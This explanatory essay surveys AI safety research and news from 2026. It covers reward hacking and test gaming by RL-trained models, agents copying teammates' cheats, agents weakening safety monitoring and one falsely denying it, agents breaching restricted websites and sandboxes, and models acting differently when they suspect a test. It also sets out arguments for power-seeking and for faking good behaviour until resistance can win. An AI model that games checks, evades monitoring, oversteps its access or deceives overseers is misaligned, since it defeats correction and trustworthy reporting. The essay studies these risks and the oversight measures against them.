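In OpenAI's early days, its researchers watched RL agents steer boats in a racing game. The agents earned points for hitting targets along the course, and according to Transformer, they drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring.

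RL encourages reward hacking because the training step depends only on the score. Suppose a coding problem is too hard for a model, so seven of its eight attempts are genuine but fail, while the eighth passes by exploiting a mistake in the test. Under GRPO, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct solution would, and the other seven get −0.38. The harder the problem, the more likely it is that a passing attempt exploited the test.

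*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed for older RL systems. Further RL did not correct the models' reward hacking. The paper concludes that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect scores, not of any particular training method.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks include processing data and speeding up programs. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mostly from worked examples, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, took them 13.9% of the time, the highest rate of the 13 models.

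The rest of their later training also differed, so RL may not explain the whole gap. RL also doesn't always produce a model that cheats. Anthropic uses it too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cheating rate of zero on the standard tasks. But models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Their training seems to suppress shortcuts only when they can find an honest solution, as one would expect from the GRPO example.

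In 72% of the cases, the model's written reasoning openly justified the shortcut, often as a reasonable way to solve the problem. This is evidence against reading most reward hacking as an attempt to deceive. Reward hacking is also fairly easy to reduce when someone can find the loopholes. When Thaman closed loopholes in the test environment, the exploit rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models did the tasks as well as before. But a rubric for business strategy also has loopholes, and nobody may know where they are until a model has learned to use them.

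### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies now run agents in large groups that read one another's work, so one agent's shortcut can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

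Agents on a team could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The figures below come from several of the experiments, all of which used the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
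| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents seem to cheat partly because they treat acceptance as permission. Among agents with no code to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but only 4 of 68 did when that sentence was left out. Agents can also see in the record a cheat that passes when honest code can't, which could be why many copied even a rejected cheat.

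Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been accepted in the record, compared with 82% if it had.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

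The 94% doesn't estimate how often working teams of agents cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and an agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules. Ordinary work seldom forces that choice. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. But an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't extend to every Claude model.

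Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe. The cheat took 27 minutes to spread. About a quarter of the agents reported it, but they had no way to stop it.

### From habits to goals

A model that exploits a faulty test may have learned only how to exploit faulty tests. To have a goal, in the sense that matters here, it has to keep steering toward the same kind of outcome when its circumstances change. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

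Vaid's results show how a habit can carry over without becoming a goal. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on their next problem, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The tendency depended mostly on the conversation, and the models' weights never changed. Training a model on such conversations might make the tendency last, but Vaid didn't test that.

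In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for goals that last, using small networks in mazes rather than language models. They rewarded each network for reaching one object, such as a red cross, then trained some of the networks again with a different object. Finally, they put pairs of objects in a maze, including shapes and colors absent from the network's training, and recorded which one it went to first.

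Nothing in the training determined what a network should do with such a pair, so it could have wandered at random. Brown and Young tested instead whether each network acted as if every object had a fixed score:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the network should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the network should choose A over C 88% of the time. A network without consistent preferences would break this pattern. Brown and Young left out some pairs of objects when they calculated the scores. In about 90% of those pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often.

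The networks also kept some of their initial preferences after the second round of training, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If language models behave similarly, decent values from early training might survive a lot of RL, but so might an unwanted goal that developers later try to train away. However, a network can easily learn something that looks like a goal in a maze with objects in it, and a network that reads text may learn quite differently.

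The evidence from language models is more about general tendencies than goals. Thaman recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and it began to misbehave on unrelated requests. Taylor and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by training on harmless kinds of reward hacking. So training a model in a narrow behavior can change how it behaves elsewhere, at least when researchers instill that behavior deliberately.

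*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether such tendencies also appear in the company's ordinary models. If models have a general character, those that do well on a test of honesty should also tend to do well on a test of cheating. Across many such tests, a single common factor explained 28% of the differences between models, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Models therefore seem to have something like a general character, but most of their behavior depends on the situation. This falls far short of a goal that a system pursues for months against its operators' wishes.

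### From goals to power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different goals call for some of the same means. Money and computing power help with almost any project, and a system can't finish a project if its operators have switched it off.

Suppose a system can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and bring about any one of nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank the ten outcomes in any order, shutdown ranks first only 10% of the time, so there is a 90% chance that staying on serves the goal better. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99%.

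But training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers aim for the exceptions. A system whose goal is to answer a question and then stop gains nothing by running longer. In the comments on his essay *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a small change in a goal can matter. An AI that wants a person to end up with power might lock him away for safety, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over later. If it instead wanted him to keep power the whole time, it would presumably let him correct it.

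Another commenter doubts that such restraints would last, because an AI that won't do something itself might build a successor that will. Someone who can't bear to pick up insects may likewise be glad to have a machine do it. A third commenter replies that an AI with real integrity would want its successors to have integrity too, as an honest person would. Nobody has built a system that could settle the disagreement.

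A system with a bad goal might also behave well for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that it can achieve 80% of its goal by cooperating. If it resists and wins, it achieves the whole goal, and if it loses, its operators shut it down and it achieves nothing. Resisting makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 80%. Until then, it would act just like a system with a good goal. Good behavior by today's models is therefore weaker evidence about more capable ones than it seems. But someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss any amount of good behavior, so it can't be the whole case for worry.

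### Human text and heavy RL

Pretraining and RL may push a model toward different behavior. Pretraining on human writing teaches it human habits, including ordinary decency, while RL rewards results. That is why Adam Marblestone considers LLMs safer than systems that learn only from experience. He told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialized LLMs first.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that today's LLMs are mostly nice but gives a reason to expect this to change. People who write something kind rarely have an ulterior motive, so a model that imitates them usually doesn't either. RL from human preferences then rewards kind behavior. This leaves the balance between models that will stay kind and models that would turn on people if they got the opportunity roughly where it was, because the two behave alike. RL with verifiable rewards selects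 for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favor models that would turn on people. He compares this to an exchange rate, with developers giving up trustworthiness to gain competence. Better practice environments should reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

He wrote this in June 2025, when his evidence was mostly theory and complaints from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more. Thaman's comparison of the two DeepSeek models fits his account. But it measures shortcuts, and a model that takes shortcuts in data processing would not necessarily betray its users.

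How much human influence remains in a model depends on how much of its ability comes from RL. Byrnes illustrates this with invented odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: one in 10^50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from preferences and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. On these numbers, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, and the two kinds of RL together multiply it by only 300. If so, the model is mostly choosing among things it learned from people.

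This is close to what Yue and colleagues concluded from their pass@k results, where RL made models more reliable at what they could already do. That result was disappointing for claim 2 but is comforting for safety. If LLMs are to reach superintelligence, RL will probably have to add abilities that human writing doesn't contain, and the human influence would shrink as those abilities grew. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can reach AGI, but he thinks that if they do, it will be by losing what makes them fairly safe now.

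*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, argues that RL rewards planning ahead, which predicting text does not. It adds that RL rewards any reasoning that leads to a right answer, so a model's written reasoning may stop reflecting how it reached the answer. A commenter replied that people can at least read the reasoning of a model trained this way, while an equally capable model that didn't write its reasoning out would do more of its thinking where nobody can see it. The commenter and the post's author agreed that adding RL to a given model makes it riskier. But the commenter was comparing models of equal ability, and the author answered that developers should avoid dangerous levels of ability in the first place.

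The blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* describes another worry, held by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety. He argues that AI's abilities lean even further than people's toward short tasks that are easy to check, and that models are worse than people at philosophy. The blogger who reports this suggests that heavy RL with verifiable rewards may be part of the cause, and that a version of the model saved partway through training might do better at open-ended work. If so, RL could make a system more dangerous without making it any less kind, because the system would be very good at reaching a goal and bad at noticing that the goal was a mistake.

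RL can also reward good behavior directly, and the results are the best evidence that it doesn't inevitably weaken a model's values. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same computing power. One had standard RL throughout. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and helpfulness, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

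In a second experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This is encouraging because good habits seem to spread beyond the subject in which a model learns them, as Betley and colleagues found that bad habits do.

The improved model was still far from safe. Its score on a test of reward hacking in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that a small addition improved the outcome, but they didn't compare the results with the model before RL, so they can't say whether standard RL had weakened any good behavior the model already had. The experiment also tested behavior, so a model that was cooperating only for the time being would have done well too.

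Developers could instead strengthen the human side of the mixture by adding many labeled examples of good behavior to pretraining. According to *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, another forum post, this can reduce misalignment even after later training. In a 2023 experiment with small models and simple behaviors, the approach worked roughly ten times as well as the alternatives. Brown and Young's finding that early preferences persist gives some reason to expect it to work in larger models, but RL on the scale that leading companies now use is a much harder test.

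### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

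Anthropic disclosed similar behavior on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

Some of the trouble at OpenAI involved groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that seems to have spread between agents through shared messages, much as in Vaid's experiments. It is unclear how strong the effect was, because the agents probably wouldn't have found the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may mostly have given them a justification for cheating. There is no evidence that any agent tried to report the others.

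None of these cases requires a hidden goal. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the weakened monitoring, but said it might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents kept trying to finish the job. Even so, over-persistence is enough to produce a small version of the argument's last step. If an agent aims only to finish a user's task and a safety measure is in the way, getting past the measure serves that aim. RL that rewards only finished tasks could train an agent to treat restrictions as obstacles.

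The disclosures are weak evidence of how common this is. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform in August, so a few dozen published cases could come from a very large number of sessions. But companies can publish only the cases they notice.

### When a model suspects a test

Newer models misbehave less in the companies' own tests. Anthropic put several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and checked whether they used things from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. Like Thaman's results, the twelvefold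 drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests that much of this misbehavior can be corrected.

However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra likewise showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from its system card.

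Good test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 960 of 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in about four of the other 40, and the testers will report a rate of 0.4%. In real work that raised no suspicion, the rate would be 10%, or 25 times as high. Suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, since a model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real work, might behave well everywhere.

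The testers could limit their analysis to the 40 cases in which the model voiced no suspicion, although it might have been suspicious without saying so. But 40 cases are too few to be reassuring, because even if the model behaved perfectly in all of them, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 7%.

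## What could keep decisions in human hands

Even if LLMs reach superintelligence, and AI improves and acts faster than people can follow (claims 1 to 3), claim 4 could still be false. People might slow the systems down, keep the power to stop them, or find ways to check their work. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and governments proposed or tried measures of all three kinds.

Under any such measure, a person who can veto a decision but can't judge it has only formal authority. Say a system proposes 100 plans, 10 of them bad, and a director who can't tell which are which vetoes 20 at random. On average she stops two bad plans and 18 good ones, so a tenth of the plans that go ahead are still bad. Making AI benevolent wouldn't solve this problem. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an essay in which Brockman and Sam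 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concede that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

### Control without following each step

One reply is that people can set goals and limits without following each step, as owners and voters do. An airline's shareholders can't fly a plane or schedule a fleet, and few voters read the laws their parliament passes, but both groups still have some power because they can judge results and replace the people in charge. Perhaps people could oversee a superintelligent system running an airline or a ministry in the same way.

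This reply shows that people can keep control without understanding every decision. But shareholders rely on much more than their votes. Accountants who understand the business check the books, rival airlines show what a well-run airline can earn, and other managers are available if the present ones fail. Without honest checking, ownership gives shareholders little control. In 2001, shareholders of the energy company Enron still had all their voting rights while false accounts hid its debts. By the time they learned the truth, their shares were nearly worthless.

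Superintelligence would weaken most of these supports. No human accountant could match it, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking, and they might share its faults. Only another AI system could replace it without a loss of ability, so people would have to choose between two systems they can't evaluate. Voters already do something similar when economists disagree, but their votes may have less influence once a government no longer needs people to carry out its orders.

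Judging by results would remain the most reliable check. People can see that fewer patients die without understanding the treatment. Foreign policy is much harder to judge this way because its results come late and can't be compared with those of the policy a government rejected. People could therefore keep the kind of control an owner has over hospitals and airlines but lose it over politics and AI research. The analogy shows that the outcome in claim 4 is avoidable, but only if people preserve independent checks, alternatives and the power to stop.

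### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow how quickly they make models more capable. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

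Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

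Slowing the development of new models would give researchers more time to understand them, but it would not ensure that they succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies build a new generation of models every six months and researchers need a year to understand each one. After three years there are six generations, and researchers understand three. If companies built one generation a year, researchers would keep up. But if each generation takes twice as long to understand as the last, the slower pace only delays the backlog. A slowdown therefore helps most if researchers are making progress.

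It also requires cooperation, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He notes that companies can't legally coordinate in some useful ways without government support. Days after he published the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

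A law would avoid that problem. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing, including for loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

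Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow the AI race, is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. The proposal could still work whatever the chief executive's motives, but Karpf's question about who sets the pace matters for claim 4. If a few executives decide how fast AI advances, some people are still in control, but almost everyone else has no more say than before.

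### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders propose to limit how capable AI becomes, and to raise the limit only when people can handle more. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called on companies to promise not to cross common limits until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools to monitor them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The limits would depend on "perplexity and other measurements".

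Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It equals e^loss, where the loss is the model's average pretraining penalty on that text. OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity defined this way can't be less than 1, so the scores are presumably losses. If they are averages per piece of text, the typical probability the models gave the right piece rose from 37% to 45%. Over the period of this seemingly small change, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open math problems.

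Altman and Brockman backed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. These limits would address the empty veto more directly than a speed limit does, because AI would not get further ahead until people could monitor it. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

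Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but found three problems with using perplexity as a limit. One, he explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that perplexity measures a model before RL. The table compares OpenAI models using figures from his post, as reported by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Its scores come from Anthropic's own capability index.

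| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to that of o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Close to that of GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Close to that of GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than that of o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that would take about a year and a half at Anthropic's old pace of 15 points a year, and loss reflects almost none of it.

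Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its ability. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of RL practice environments, and he cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Byrnes is right that heavy RL wears away the decency that models learn from human text, a limit on perplexity alone could make AI more dangerous at any given level of ability.

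These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki also asked for other measurements. Kaplan suggests measuring the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover what perplexity misses but would be harder to measure. A model that detects signs of a test might hide its ability to evade monitoring, but faking its predictions of ordinary text throughout pretraining would be much harder.

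A limit on each model's capability would also leave the number of copies unrestricted. If Genewein and colleagues are right that millions of fast, human-level systems might together amount to superintelligence, every model could stay below the limit while the group went far beyond it. The limit would also do little to stop an organization from handing its decisions to a system that is no cleverer than its staff but is cheaper.

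Enforcing the limit would get harder every year as training gets cheaper. If training costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running AI to fall, then within about five years thousands of developers could afford a training run that only a few companies can afford today. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave falling costs as one reason superintelligence would be hard to stop. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than give up human control, but a promise by today's leading companies doesn't bind the developers who could cross the limit later.

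### The power to stop

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has since run frontier training without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

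This is fast enough to prevent some disasters. For example, copying 500 gigabytes of model weights over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes more than an hour. But 30,000 agents each acting once a minute would take about 17,500 actions before the halt, and a single wrong action could delete a database.

The 35 seconds also start only when the order is given, so someone has to notice the problem first. Fortune reported that one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a police website. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, so a faster halt would have made no difference. The halt also depends on agents being unable to interfere with the monitoring, and in two of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October, its agents had weakened the monitoring.

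A full stop is easier to use than a veto because people only need to know that something is wrong, and don't have to judge each decision. Restarting is harder. Before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, OpenAI now requires a review and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the model is safe. If the reviewers can't understand the model, they are in the same position as the director who has a veto but can't judge the decisions, except that they can refuse everything.

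How long a company can refuse depends on its rivals. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In METR's recent data, the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival that kept working for those 11 days would have increased its models' task length by about 7%, and in six months it would have more than tripled it. A company can therefore stop briefly now and then without falling far behind, but it can stop for long only if other companies stop too.

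The pauses are good evidence that people still control the development of AI at OpenAI in at least one important sense. They are weaker evidence about control after AI is in wide use. An AI company that stops a training run loses time and money, but a hospital that switches off the system all its treatment depends on would lose patients unless its doctors could take over. Stopping is a remedy for a system that misbehaves, but it can reverse gradual delegation only if someone has paid to keep an alternative ready.

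### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees would get much the same access as its own staff. In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Outsiders usually know only what AI companies tell them, so these assessors could provide some of the independent checking that accountants do for shareholders.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

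In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Such a table makes it much harder for a company to hide a damaging finding by claiming it is confidential, though readers still can't check the secret evidence themselves.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR can only report what it finds, whereas a banking regulator can order a bank to change what it is doing. An assessor who discovers a dangerous training run has to persuade the company to act, or alert a government that may have no legal power to intervene. Companies also accepted these arrangements voluntarily, which is why Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators.

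Six people can't follow 30,000 agents, so they have to check the company's methods and figures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Figures on computing power would be especially useful alongside a limit on perplexity, because they could reveal that a company was moving its effort into RL to get around the limit.

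### AI that works on alignment

If AI speeds up research on its own abilities, it could also speed up research on its safety. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

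The result matters because a shortage of human researchers is one reason safety work might fall behind. A company could run thousands of such agents, and a slowdown would give them time to work. But the study covered failures that researchers had already identified and could measure, and AI does best on that kind of problem. If a system behaves well until it has a chance to win, there may be no failure to measure before then. The TASTE test also suggests that models are still poor at judging which safety proposals deserve attention.

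The part of alignment research that nobody can measure limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose alignment researchers spend half their time reducing measurable failures and the other half finding out what to measure. If AI did the first half instantly and people still had to do the second, the research would go only twice as fast. It would still fall behind if research on AI's abilities sped up threefold. Automating alignment research therefore works best alongside a slowdown in AI development, which would give people more time for the work they still have to do themselves.

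AI helpers could also check decisions that people can't follow. This works for the Riemann proof because the checking programs are separate from Claude, and people understand what counts as a valid step. Alignment has no such checker, so if people ask one model whether another is safe, they have to trust the model they ask, which they don't understand either. They could start with a weaker model they know well, but it may miss the same things they would.

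### What governments have promised

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as morally binding, which means no court can enforce it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

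The United States and China have moved closer on AI safety, though not steadily. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Within days, Trump rejected calls for cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

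The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even an unwritten promise lets each side publicly hold the other to it. But neither government has explained how it would verify the other's compliance, and a country that expected its rival to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first.

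Britain has called for a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published a statement that humans must always remain in control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

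None of these commitments yet gives anyone a legal power to stop a dangerous system. Their wording also allows a human to count as "involved" in a military decision by approving a target in 14 seconds on a machine's advice. A law could require more than a signature, for example by making organizations insert known errors among the decisions their staff approve and report how many the staff catch. An army or hospital whose reviewers caught almost none would then have to admit that its staff had formal authority over the decisions but did not control them.
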